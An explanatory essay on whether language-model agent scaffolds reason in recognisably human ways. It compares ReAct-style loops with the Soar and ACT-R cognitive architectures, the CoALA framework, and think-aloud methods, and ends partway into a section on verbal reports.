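# Do agent scaffolds built from language models reason in recognisably human ways?

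## Agent scaffolds and what would count as reasoning like a person

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. An agent scaffold is the program around such a model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and a control loop, so that the model can work on a task over many steps instead of answering once. Engineers label the parts of a scaffold "planner", "memory" or "critic" and draw them as boxes joined by arrows. Psychologists have drawn the mind in the same style since 1958, when the first flow diagram of a cognitive theory appeared, according to the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*. The diagrams are alike, but it is unsettled whether these agents reach their results in ways that someone who studies human thinking would recognise.

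### From predicting text to acting

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, a program picks a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the network's billions of connection weights until it assigns high probability to the tokens that follow in a very large body of text. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) treat this training objective as one of the few things about these systems that researchers understand well, because people wrote it down. The network acquired its procedures for meeting that objective during training, without anyone writing them down.

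A model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a "stateless text-completion engine". Another program has to put any necessary information from the first call into the prompt for the second. The model also cannot open a file or run a command on its own. It can write text that requests these actions, and the scaffold carries them out.

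Most current agents do this in a loop set out in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought, then an action. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. *SkVM* (2026) uses the same cycle as its working definition of an agent and names Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw among the widely used programs that run it. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out.

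At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ, the record of everything it has observed and done, and selects an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* contains every possible string of language. A thought is a member of *L*. It doesn't change the outside world or bring back an observation, and only lengthens the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought). In this design, a written thought can therefore affect later behaviour only as text that the model reads on its next pass, and an experimenter can access it there.

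Yao and colleagues took the idea from people, and they cite psychological work on inner speech. Their example is a cook who mutters between actions, to keep track of progress or to replace missing salt with soy sauce. They describe the resulting records as human-like, but they put some of that likeness in by hand. The model in their main experiments, Google's PaLM-540B, had fixed weights and learned the format from a handful of worked examples in its prompt. Human annotators had made these examples by typing their thoughts above their own actions. A text predictor prompted with people's notes would be expected to produce traces that resemble them.

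The vocabulary is less settled than the design, and many engineers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports a finer distinction, in which the scaffold is what engineers assemble before the model runs and the harness is the layer that executes it. It adds that the two do not stay separate in practice, because the running program keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. Here, "scaffold" refers to both.

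### One bug, step by step

Suppose a calendar library has a function that counts the days between two dates, and a user reports that the count is one day short whenever the interval includes 29 February. A developer passes the report to an agent.

The scaffold begins by building a prompt. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents a scaffold that does this from blocks of text: an identity for the agent, notes from earlier sessions, instructions for each tool, facts about the machine, rules of conduct and specialised skills. If the scaffold has a planner, it calls the planner first and gives it the bug report, a list of the library's files and an instruction to plan without acting. The planner returns a few lines: reproduce the error, find the function, correct it, run the tests. The scaffold pastes these lines into the next prompt. The plan is only text in that prompt, and no mechanism yet makes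 the later steps follow it.

In the next call, the model receives the report, the plan and the tool descriptions. It writes a thought about locating the function and a request to search the files for its name. The scaffold runs the search and appends a file name and a line number. The model then requests the file, notes in its next thought that the code multiplies the number of years by 365, and writes an edit. The scaffold saves the edit, runs the tests on request and returns the output. One test fails because the new code treats 1900 as a leap year. The model writes a second correction, and the tests pass. It then produces a closing message with no tool request, which the scaffold treats as the signal to stop.

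Scaffolds manage memory in two ways. A long job can outgrow the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the scaffold checks the length each round and replaces older material with something shorter once the text passes a threshold. A separate store may hold notes from previous jobs, such as the command that runs a library's tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sorts these provisions into short-term, working and long-term memory. The terms come from psychology, but here they refer to the context window, a scratchpad file and a searchable database.

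| Module | Receives | Returns | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Bug report, file list, instruction to plan | A list of steps | A call to the language model |
| Acting step | Report, plan, record so far, tool descriptions | A thought and a tool request | A call to the language model |
| Tools | A search, an edit or a command | Output or an error message | Ordinary software |
| Compaction | A record that has grown too long | A shorter record | Often a call to the language model |
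| Long-term memory | A query | Stored notes | A database search |
| Critic or verifier | The proposed change, test results | Approval or a list of faults | A model call, or code that runs tests |

Four of the six rows can be the same network with the same weights. In that case, the wording of the prompt and the point in the loop at which the scaffold sends it make one call the planner and another the critic. Some scaffolds route different subtasks to different models, but the diagram looks the same either way, so a reader cannot tell from it how many distinct mechanisms there are.

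This limits what the diagram can explain. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* sets out the philosopher Robert Cummins's account of how dividing a capacity into parts can explain it. The parts must be simpler than the whole, and the division must end in components simple enough for a physical law to explain. Otherwise every box contains something else that needs explaining, an objection that goes back to Gilbert Ryle. A planner that consists of a call to a large language model fails the first requirement, because the model is as complicated as anything in the system and might well have fixed the bug without the other boxes.

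Scaffolds also differ widely in how they arrive at a correction. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built special commands for viewing and editing code because they considered language models a new kind of computer user with needs of their own. *SWE-MILE* (2026) compares that design with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a bare command line, and Agentless, which replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating. Rombaut read the source code of thirteen coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) and found, as *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports, that most of them combine several kinds of loop. Any of these systems might return the same two-line change to the calendar library, as might a human programmer who had seen the mistake before and went straight to the line, so the change alone would not show which of them had written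 it.

### Same answers by different routes

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before language models existed, and they usually start from a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr. It describes an information-processing system at three levels: computational (what problem it solves, and why that problem), algorithmic (what representations and steps it uses) and implementation (what physical parts carry out the steps). Marr's example was a cash register. Addition is the right operation for it because the order in which a customer presents the goods should not affect the bill. The method it uses to add is a separate question, and a register made of gears could use the same method as one made of transistors.

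For the calendar bug, the computational level is the mapping from a report and a body of code to a change that makes the function correct. The agent and a programmer can match completely at this level. They plainly differ at the implementation level, but few people would count this against the agent because, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes, the same algorithm can be run in Python on a laptop or carried out by a person sorting index cards. Claims that an agent reasons as people do are therefore mostly claims about the algorithmic level.

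An agent has two sets of procedures at the algorithmic level. The first is the scaffold's source code, including the loop, the prompts and the stopping rules, which anyone with access can read. The second operates inside each model call. Training produced these procedures, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers have great difficulty recovering them from billions of automatically tuned parameters. A scaffold's code could therefore follow a textbook theory of human problem-solving while the model calls worked quite differently. Ku and colleagues mention a relevant proposal from Allen Newell and John Anderson to divide the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the fixed architecture that runs it. Newell and Anderson also developed Soar and ACT-R, respectively, the two classical attempts to specify such an architecture for the human mind.

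The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn supplied two terms that are useful for comparing agent scaffolds with people. As Dawson (2013) explains in *Mind Body World*, two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run on the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations. Weak equivalence does not establish strong equivalence, because indefinitely many algorithms can compute the same input-output mapping. Dawson describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that found keywords in a sentence and inserted fragments of the sentence into ready-made replies. Some users could hardly believe it was not a person.

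Arithmetic is the clearest case, and Pylyshyn uses it in *What is Cognitive Science?* To add 47 and 38, a schoolchild adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 85. A computer represents the numbers in binary, combines 101111 and 100110 into 1010101, and prints 85. The two will agree on every sum the child gets right, but each is a poor model of how the other works, and a psychologist who offered the computer's method as a theory of the child would be wrong.

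### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that an agent works as people do comes in three grades, each harder to obtain than the last: the agent gives the same answers as people, it shows the same behavioural signatures, or it has the same causal organisation.

Giving the *same answers* as people is called weak equivalence, and benchmark scores measure little else. It is roughly a necessary condition for reasoning like a person, since we can learn little about how people do a task from a system that cannot do it.

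*Same behavioural signatures* means that the two systems share unintended patterns in timing, difficulty, error or intermediate steps. The child slows down when a sum has more carries, and a child who forgets the carry answers 75, which is ten too low. The binary adder shows neither pattern, so we could tell the two apart from their times and mistakes alone.

Saul Sternberg's memory-scanning experiments, which *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes, show how response times can distinguish two search methods that give the same answers. People memorised a short list, saw a test item and indicated as fast as they could whether it had been on the list. Suppose that checking one item takes a constant time *k*. A search that runs through the whole list of *n* items before responding adds *kn* to the response time, whether the answer is yes or no. A search that stops on finding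 the item also adds *kn* for a "no", but on average only *k*(*n* + 1)/2 for a "yes", so as lists get longer, response times for "yes" should rise half as steeply as those for "no". Sternberg found that both rose at the same rate and concluded that people search the whole list.

This grade of evidence needs more care with language models than with people, as one of Pylyshyn's examples shows. A sealed box transmits English in Morse code as electrical pulses. A single spike nearly always follows a double one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. This regularity comes from the messages, which follow the spelling rule "i before e except after c", and it would disappear if the box sent German. An observer who didn't know this might try to explain the pattern by the box's circuitry.

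A language model has learned from an immense amount of human writing, so some human patterns in its output may come from that text. Ku and colleagues report that similarity ratings from GPT-4, a model from 2023, arrange the colours in the familiar colour wheel. People arrive at that arrangement with the help of sight, but GPT-4 had learned largely from text, and the way people write about colour seems to have been enough. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues more broadly that behaviour that once seemed to require symbolic rules in the human mind is now weaker evidence for them, because neural networks without such rules built in can produce it too. A pattern shared by people and models is still some evidence that they reason alike, and it is stronger evidence when the training text is unlikely to have contained the pattern.

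Finding a pattern in a model's performance that people don't show is often more informative than finding one they share. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. Ku and colleagues attribute this to 30 appearing more often in ordinary writing, and training on next-token prediction would be expected to produce this kind of fault. People counting with a finger on the page don't do eighty points worse at 29 than at 30. Later models may well have lost this fault, but the same method can still be used to look for others.

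*Same causal organisation* is the most demanding grade. It requires that the parts of the two systems depend on one another in the same way, so that the same interference has the same effect on both. If the child is told that nothing carries from the units column, the answer drops from 85 to 75. The binary adder also has carries, but none of them stands for a ten, so the same interference cannot be applied to it. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that, for human beings, choosing between rival computational models requires evidence about the neural processes that realise them, and that timing data and verbal reports alone will not settle the choice. In artificial networks, the corresponding technique is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces the values at one place in the network and observes the effect on the output. Ku and colleagues insist on a step of this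 kind because finding that a network encodes information does not establish that the network uses it.

### Testing a module against its label

Scaffolds allow a version of this experiment that needs no access to the network, because their modules exchange text, which is easy to change. In the intervention test, researchers change the content of one module while keeping the model, the task and the rest of the scaffold fixed, then check whether behaviour changes as that module's label predicts.

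In the calendar example, an experimenter could let the planner write its plan, then replace the line about the day-counting function with one that directs the agent to the module for printing calendars. If the plan guides the agent, the agent should open the printing code first, or at least note the conflict in writing and revise the plan. If it still goes straight to the day-counting function, the plan was not guiding it, however sensible it looked. Similarly, the experimenter could change the test command saved in the memory store, or make a tool return a false result.

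Deleting a module is a cruder experiment than altering its content, as the ReAct results illustrate. Yao and colleagues tested their agent on 134 unseen games in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. With thoughts included in the worked examples, the best prompt succeeded in 71 per cent of games. With the thoughts removed from the same examples, the best result was 45 per cent. The reasoning may not account for the whole 26-point gap, because removing the thoughts also removes any benefit of simply writing more text before acting. In a further condition, the agent still wrote thoughts, but only to restate the situation and what remained to be done, and the best result was 53 per cent. This suggests that the content matters, but later experiments in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) suggest that success depended instead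 on how closely the worked examples resembled the task.

If corrupting the plan has no effect on what an agent does, the agent may never have used plans, or it may have noticed the corruption and recovered without saying so. Recovery is possible because the bug report stays in the prompt when the plan changes, and a capable model can work out a good plan again from the report alone. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter can have the plan specify something the report leaves open, such as which of two equally good corrections to make, and see whether the agent follows it.

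Passing the intervention test shows that a module does the job its label names, but not that it does the job as a person would. A store that returns, word for word, every file the agent has ever opened would pass any reasonable test of memory, because changing a stored line would change the agent's later edits. No human programmer remembers code word for word like this. Conversely, an agent might make very human mistakes, such as forgetting a requirement from early in a long job, while its "memory" module contributes nothing and the mistakes come from how the model handles long text.

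## What Soar and ACT-R specify and what agent scaffolds have taken from them

Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, sets of memories and processes that stay the same from task to task while the knowledge loaded into them changes. Like agent scaffolds, they have a component labelled "memory", with rules that determine what enters it, what brings an item back out and, in ACT-R, how many milliseconds that takes. Laird, one of Soar's original developers, traces many of the differences between the two to their aims in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). ACT-R's developers mainly want to model human behaviour and Soar's mainly want to build general AI agents, though researchers have used each for the other purpose.

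### One decision in Soar

Soar's skills consist of production rules, if-then rules that can fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory. The official Soar manual introduces them with a puzzle in which three blocks lie on a table and the program has to stack them with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. Working memory holds the situation as short statements, for instance that one object is a block, that its name is A and that it is on the table.

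*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) divides Soar's decision cycle into five phases. The input phase adds new information from perception and long-term memory. In the elaboration phase, all matching rules fire in parallel. Some draw inferences, for example that a block with nothing on top of it is clear. Others propose operators, which are possible next actions. In an example with three blocks, the rules initially propose six operators, because each block could go on either of the other two. Other rules compare the proposed operators and issue preferences, which mark an operator as better than another, as the best available, or as ruled out. When no more rules fire, the selection phase begins, and a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select a single operator. In the application phase, further rules carry out that operator by changing working memory or issuing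 a motor command. The output phase passes on any motor command.

The manual's program contains preferences that permit a random choice among the moves, so Soar picks one. Without them, Soar would have six candidates and no basis for choosing, which its designers call an impasse. Soar detects three types of impasse: no rule has proposed an operator, several proposals tie or conflict, or the program has selected an operator but lacks the rules to carry it out. The type determines what would resolve the impasse; a tie, for instance, requires a new preference.

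Soar responds to the tie by opening a substate, a separate working area linked to the original state. In the Soar tutorial, the substate contains the type of impasse and a list of the tied operators, which the program then evaluates one by one. The evaluation uses the same decision cycle as the original state. It might apply each move to an imagined copy of the blocks and check the outcome against the goal. Putting B on C builds the lower part of the tower, while putting C on A makes a pile that the program would later have to take apart. The substate returns one result to the original state, a preference for moving B onto C. This resolves the tie, and Soar deletes the rest of the substate. A change in the world can also end an impasse. In one of Laird's examples, a person takes away all the blocks but one while the agent is deliberating. Only one proposal remains, so Soar deletes the substate.

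The returned result also triggers learning, which Soar's developers call chunking. Soar keeps a record of the substate's reasoning. According to the Soar manual, each entry holds both the facts that a rule matched and the rule's conditions. Chunking works backwards through this record from the result, keeping facts that belonged to the original state as conditions and going further back when it reaches a fact that the substate created. In the blocks example, if working memory lists the goal, this could leave the conditions that B and C are clear, C is on the table, the goal has B on C, and the move has been proposed. These become the "if" part of a new rule, and the preference becomes the "then" part. The next time these conditions hold, the rule fires during elaboration and the tie doesn't arise. The colour of the blocks would not be among the conditions, because the reasoning never used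 it.

The coding agent in the calendar example also hit an obstacle when its first correction treated 1900 as a leap year. Its scaffold did not classify the failure, protect the existing code while the model looked for a fix, or store a rule for later century years. The model may do something equivalent inside its network, but the scaffold does not require it to.

### One sum in ACT-R

ACT-R's rules can test much less information than Soar's. Its working memory is a fixed set of buffers attached to modules for goals, memory retrieval, vision, movement and so on. Each buffer holds one chunk, a small record such as "7 + 8 = 15" (in Soar, "chunk" means a learned rule). *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) briefly explains how these parts produce behaviour.

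When the schoolchild adds 47 and 38, the goal buffer holds the units column, 7 and 8. Two production rules might match it, one that requests the sum from long-term memory and one that starts counting up from 8. Only one rule can fire at a time, so the choice depends on utility, a number that summarises the rewards that have followed each rule in the past. If the first rule fires, memory places one chunk, "7 + 8 = 15", in the retrieval buffer. Another rule then matches that chunk, writes 5 and records the carry.

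When a reward *R* arrives, a time Δ*t* after a rule fired, ACT-R updates the rule's utility *U* at a learning rate α:

*U*ₙ = *U*ₙ₋₁ + α[(*R* − Δ*t*) − *U*ₙ₋₁]

Stocco and colleagues print the bracket with its sign reversed, which would push utility away from the reward. Suppose the retrieval and counting rules both start with a utility of 4, the learning rate is 0.2, and a reward of 10 arrives two seconds after the retrieval rule fires. The retrieval rule's utility rises to 4 + 0.2 × (8 − 4) = 4.8. Because of noise, the rule with the higher utility isn't always chosen. The probability of choosing rule *i* is exp(*U*ᵢ/*h*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all matching rules, where *h* grows with the noise. If *h* is 1, the child's chance of retrieving the sum instead of counting rises from 50 to 69 per cent.

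Each firing takes 50 milliseconds by default. Retrieving a chunk is faster when its activation is higher, and activation reflects how recently and how often the model has used the chunk. The model therefore predicts how long the child will take over each sum, with longer times for sums the child has rarely practised. An experimenter can test these predictions by timing the child, but modellers usually adjust several parameters to the data first, which makes the test less severe. Stocco and colleagues found that none of 15 recent ACT-R journal papers used likelihood, the standard statistical measure of how probable the observed data are under a model. The usual measures are correlations and squared errors, which can mislead when a model's equations are non-linear, as ACT-R's often are.

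ACT-R also learns new rules. When two rules fire in succession, it can merge them. In the addition example, the merged rule would write 5 and carry 1 on seeing 7 and 8, with no retrieval. The new rule starts with low utility and displaces the old pair only after ACT-R has created it repeatedly, so the model speeds up gradually with practice. In Soar, a rule made by chunking works at full strength from the first time. Human data favoured ACT-R on this point. Laird reports that to model human skill learning closely, his group had to alter Soar so that it too needed to learn a rule several times before using it.

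Soar and ACT-R both belong to what Laird and others call the Common Model of Cognition, in which planning, language and thinking about one's own thinking have no modules of their own and all arise from long sequences of the same basic cycle. A scaffold with a separate planner and critic differs in this respect from the two best-known computational theories of the mind.

### How CoALA maps language agents onto the tradition

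Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) made the most influential attempt to connect the two kinds of system in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. Their framework, CoALA, starts from the origin of production rules in mathematical logic, where Emil Post studied rules for rewriting strings of symbols, such as *XYZ* → *XWZ*, in 1943. A language model also turns one string into another, by adding a continuation *Y* to a prompt *X*, which can be written as the production *X* → *XY*. Many continuations are possible, and the model assigns each a probability *P*(*Y* | *X*), so Sumers and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic production system.

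On this view, prompting techniques are sequences of productions. When a scaffold asks a model to criticise its own answer, the question *Q* becomes *QA* with the first answer, *QAC* with the critique, and *QACA* with the second answer. If the model supplies the rules, something else has to decide when to apply them, and Sumers and colleagues propose borrowing that control mechanism from cognitive architectures.

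The comparison is sound in that both systems rewrite strings. But Sumers and colleagues note that a list of rewriting rules in a fixed order of priority can carry out any computation, so fitting the format is almost no evidence of how a system thinks. Soar and ACT-R became theories of the mind by restricting this format. A modeller can also read the conditions of the Soar rule that proposed moving B onto C, whereas a language model has no rules that can be read this way. Sumers and colleagues give this as its main disadvantage as a production system.

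CoALA describes an agent by its memories, its actions and how it makes decisions. Working memory holds whatever the scaffold carries from one model call to the next. Long-term memory consists, as in Soar, of episodic memory for past events, semantic memory for facts and procedural memory for skills. Procedural memory includes both the model's weights and the scaffold's code. The agent can take external actions, which act on the outside world, and internal ones, which are retrieving, reasoning and storing. In each decision cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it.

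Sumers and colleagues fitted existing agents into this scheme. ReAct has only the proposal step, with no evaluation or selection. SayCan, a kitchen robot system from 2022, has only evaluation, because it scores a fixed list of 551 skills. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and can return to an earlier one, has all three planning steps. Sumers and colleagues found that most agents of the time stopped at proposing a single action. Such an agent cannot have a tie between operators because it never has two to compare.

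CoALA does not settle what should happen when a decision fails. An agent that rejects all its candidate actions returns to the proposal step, and Soar's impasse, the source of its planning and much of its learning, appears only in a footnote. CoALA also does not require any particular law of retrieval or make any claims about timing. A keyword search and a store that mimics human forgetting would both count as retrieval from long-term memory. This breadth is useful for comparing agents, which is mostly how Sumers and colleagues use CoALA, but it also means that fitting the framework does not show that an agent resembles a person.

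### Which mechanisms current agents have

In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) examined which mechanisms current agents have, one mechanism at a time. They compared ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for running agents, including LangGraph, OpenHands and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and with 42 systems that each concentrate on one mechanism. They stopped collecting material on 26 July 2026. For each mechanism, they recorded what information it uses, what triggers it, what it controls, what persists, what happens on failure, what it learns and how it manages resources.

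Each match received two codes. The E code records the kind of relation:

- E1: the modern source names the older architecture as the origin of the mechanism.
- E2: the modern system has a corresponding structure of state and control.
- E3: it solves the same control problem with a different internal organisation.
- E4: the two have a similar layout, with no evidence that one influenced the other.

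The D code records how fully a system implements a mechanism. D0 means the system has only a similar idea or label, and D1 means it has a function the agent can call, such as "save to memory". D2 requires explicit stored state. D3 requires a trigger that takes effect by itself while the agent runs, and D4 requires that experience change how the mechanism behaves later. Each code applies to a single mechanism, so a system can score D4 on one mechanism and still lack most of the architecture that mechanism came from.

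Fan and Lan use four tests so that similar vocabulary alone does not count as a match. A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of an agent's state, counts as a Soar substate only if a typed impasse opens it and the recovery work stays inside it. A message bus carries messages between components, but to match the LIDA architecture it must also make contents compete for a small workspace and broadcast the winner to every process. Handing a task to another agent counts as forming an intention in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition only if the commitment lasts until a stated condition releases it. A guardrail that blocks an action matches the upper level in MIDCA only if it also diagnoses the failure and can replace the method of reasoning.

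| Architecture | What it specifies | Deepest match | What current systems still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Memory access and rule choice under time limits | E3/D4 | One law joining activation, retrieval time and utility |
| Soar | Typed impasse, substate, compiled solution | E3/D4 | The whole chain in one system |
| CLARION | Explicit rules and practised habits that train each other | E2/D4 | A dependable choice between habit and deliberation across domains |
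| LIDA | Competition for a limited workspace, then broadcast | E3/D4 | Learning which contents deserve admission |
| Hearsay-II | Specialists adding to a shared partial solution | E4/D2 | A scheduler that chooses the most useful next contribution |
| BDI | Commitments with conditions for release | E1/D3 | General rules for keeping, suspending or dropping a goal |
| MIDCA | Diagnosis with power to change the method | E3/D4 | A change of method during the run |
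| ICARUS | Hierarchies of skills tied to perceived situations | E3/D4 | No missing control chain |
| EPIC | Parallel processors with fixed times and bottlenecks | E3/D3 | One scheme of interruption covering resources and risks |
| Sigma | Uncertainty carried through inference and decision | E3/D3 | One estimate of uncertainty used from memory through to stopping |

Six of the ten families have a match at D4, so experience-dependent control is no longer rare in research systems. Documented descent from the older architectures is rare, and BDI has the only E1 code in the table. Fan and Lan list a few explicit bridges elsewhere, including CoALA, but they class most of the matches as cases in which engineers reached a comparable solution independently. "Taken from" is therefore too strong for much of what scaffolds share with the older architectures.

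Parts of what Soar specifies exist in separate agent systems. PALADIN sorts tool errors into types and looks up a recovery for each. Shepherd lets an agent return to an earlier point in its run, branch off and replay from there. Reflexion has the model write a lesson after a failed attempt and puts it into later prompts. Sumers and colleagues quote one such lesson, that there is no dishwasher in the kitchen. A Soar rule made by chunking would include the conditions on which that conclusion depended, such as which kitchen the agent was in. With the written note, the model has to work out each time whether the lesson applies.

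Fan and Lan first identified six combinations of mechanisms that no system seemed to have, then searched for counterexamples. They found one in GraSP, which chooses among learned skills according to its confidence, checks each step, makes limited repairs and falls back on fresh planning when the repairs fail. Five remain:

- memory activation tied to retrieval time and the usefulness of the resulting action;
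- a typed impasse with a protected substate and a compiled solution;
- competition for a limited workspace, with learning from what the broadcast achieved;
- lasting commitments, with rules for reconsidering them and authority to change method;
- uncertainty that governs resources, interruption and stopping.

They attribute the gaps partly to engineers building scaffolds from replaceable parts that do not share authority. A memory module cannot interrupt the tool scheduler unless both use a common record of the agent's state. In their own design, the language model makes a proposal *p*ₜ and a separate governor *G* selects the action *a*ₜ = *G*(*x*ₜ, *p*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the agent's stored state, including its goals, budget and open failures. In current agents, *G* is often implicit in the application code, or the scaffold leaves the decision to another model call.

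A single coder assigned all the codes, and Fan and Lan call them provisional until a second person has recoded the D3 and D4 cases. The D codes also record the deepest example found for each architecture, so they don't show what an ordinary coding agent contains. More importantly, the D scale does not measure human likeness. Several systems are coded D4 in the ACT-R row because they learn what to store or retrieve, but they lack the law that links activation to retrieval time, which is what allowed psychologists to check ACT-R against human response times.

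### Language models joined to Soar and ACT-R

Some researchers have connected a language model directly to one of the architectures. In *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) tried to transfer ACT-R's decision-making into a model from the Llama family. The task was to choose whether to speed up the pre-assembly or the assembly stage of a production line without adding too many defects. They wrote an ACT-R model with novice, intermediate and expert strategies and ran it for 2,012 decisions on 32 problem sets. It tended to progress from novice to expert over runs of 15 or 16 trials. They converted its decision traces into numerical vectors, combined these with the last layers of the language model, and trained the language model to predict the ACT-R model's decisions.

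The resulting system, LLM-ACTR, did better on the task than language models prompted to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues call its decisions human-aligned, but the alignment is indirect. Feedback from plant managers helped to define the problems, while all 2,012 training decisions came from the ACT-R simulation. If the ACT-R model is wrong about how managers learn, LLM-ACTR will have learned its errors. LLM-ACTR also does not run ACT-R's cycle when it answers. It was trained on a record of what that cycle produced, which does not ensure that the network makes its predictions through anything like buffers and competing rules.

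*CogRec* and *NL2GenSym* combine Soar's cycle with a language model. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommender system, an impasse triggers a call to the language model, and chunking turns the model's advice into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses a language model to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. Its worked example is the water-jug puzzle. Both address an old weakness of Soar and ACT-R, which is that people must write large numbers of rules by hand.

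CogRec's version of chunking also shows how much the original mechanism depends on the way Soar reasons in a substate. Soar can find the conditions for a new rule because it records which rules fired in the substate. A language model's answer comes without such a record, so the conditions have to come from another source, such as the model's own account of its reasons, which may be wrong. Laird adds that chunking requires the decisions in a substate to be deterministic, whereas a scaffold normally samples a language model's output at random. A hybrid can therefore reproduce the sequence of impasse, answer and new rule without the guarantee that made the new rule safe to reuse in Soar.

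These hybrids provide little evidence about how closely scaffolds resemble people. Wu and colleagues report gains over other language-model systems. A test of human likeness would compare a hybrid's errors and response times with those of people learning the same task, as modellers have long done with ACT-R alone.

### Cognitive models as design templates

In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) object that CoALA leaves open how to build an agent. They suggest starting instead from narrower models, each of which psychologists developed for one ability and tested on people. Their "template" is a directed graph without loops. Each node is a language model or tool that takes in text and returns text, and the arrows fix the order in which the nodes run.

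One of their examples is a 2023 agent based on the theory of Rational Speech Acts, in which a speaker chooses words by reasoning about how a listener will interpret them. The agent's five modules draw up advice, write candidate messages, profile the audience, simulate its reactions and pick the best message. Human judges preferred the agent's suggestions to those of simpler versions. Another example, the planner MAP, has modules with functions that neuroscientists attribute to the prefrontal cortex.

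Liu and colleagues recommend templates because they work and because people can follow what the agent is doing. They don't judge templates by their fidelity to the mind, and a template can lose much of that fidelity. The Rational Speech Acts model is a mathematical model that assigns a probability to every possible utterance, and researchers test those probabilities against human choices. The five-module agent keeps the order of the steps but lets a language model carry out each one by any method. A second agent in their survey keeps more of the theory by using separate language model calls to estimate how well each utterance fits the context, then sampling an utterance according to Bayes's rule. Its choice probabilities could at least be compared with those of human players.

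A graph without loops also limits which theories can serve as templates. Soar opens a substate only when it reaches an impasse, and may open another within that substate, so the depth of its reasoning depends on the problem. A fixed graph could allow this nesting only inside one of its nodes or by running the whole graph again.

### Whether agents need these mechanisms

An engineer might argue that an agent can be useful without these mechanisms. Fan and Lan concede that a mechanism with a purpose in cognitive modelling may be needless overhead in software, and they do not claim that the five missing combinations would improve performance. Sumers and colleagues point out that a digital agent can restart a task or run many copies of itself, so the best way for it to make decisions may differ from ours. They also consider that a stronger model might handle memory and evaluation within its own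 network. These are strong arguments about usefulness, and only experiments that add one of these mechanisms while keeping the model and the task fixed could answer them. They do not support the claim that agents reason as people do, because they are reasons for agents to work differently.

Soar and ACT-R are hard to use as a standard for human reasoning, partly because they differ on basic matters. ACT-R confines working memory to a few buffers, while Soar sets no limit on it, which Laird acknowledges makes Soar less likely to reproduce how people manage short-term memory. ACT-R's limit, however, makes complex planning and reflection harder to achieve. Laird imagines combining Soar's operators with a small working memory, but leaves open whether the result would match human limits. Both architectures also lack some familiar features of human thought, such as the feeling that a name is on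 the tip of one's tongue. Both are built on the assumption that symbols and rules capture how the mind works, and cognitive scientists disagree about whether that is true.

An agent without impasses or typed buffers may therefore still resemble people in ways that Soar and ACT-R do not, and an agent that reproduced either architecture perfectly would also reproduce its errors. Agent developers could usefully borrow the practice of committing to predictions. ACT-R's 50-millisecond figure may be wrong, and people's response times can help show whether it is. A language agent's delays depend on its hardware and server load, and no developer presents them as a model of human thinking.

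## Written reasoning compared with people thinking aloud

Psychologists can ask people to say what they are thinking as they work on a problem. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used recordings of such sessions in developing the General Problem Solver, one of the first computer models of human thought. A language model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before it answers, looks much like a transcript of one of these sessions. Researchers can give people and models the same problems and code both records with the same scheme, but the value of the comparison depends on how closely the two kinds of record match.

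### What people can report

The theory behind the think-aloud method comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). A participant solves a problem while voicing whatever thoughts come up. Researchers treat the recording as data for a theory to explain, like a response time, and do not assume that it describes the mind accurately. On this account, people can voice only what they are attending to, which is held in a short-term memory with room for about four familiar items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might mention the 7, the carried 3, the partial product 315 and the answer, 765. But most adults who add 3 and 4 retrieve 7 directly from long-term memory, so they have no intermediate steps to report. Longer procedures also become faster and more automatic with practice. Their intermediate steps then stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert does not report steps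 that a beginner would.

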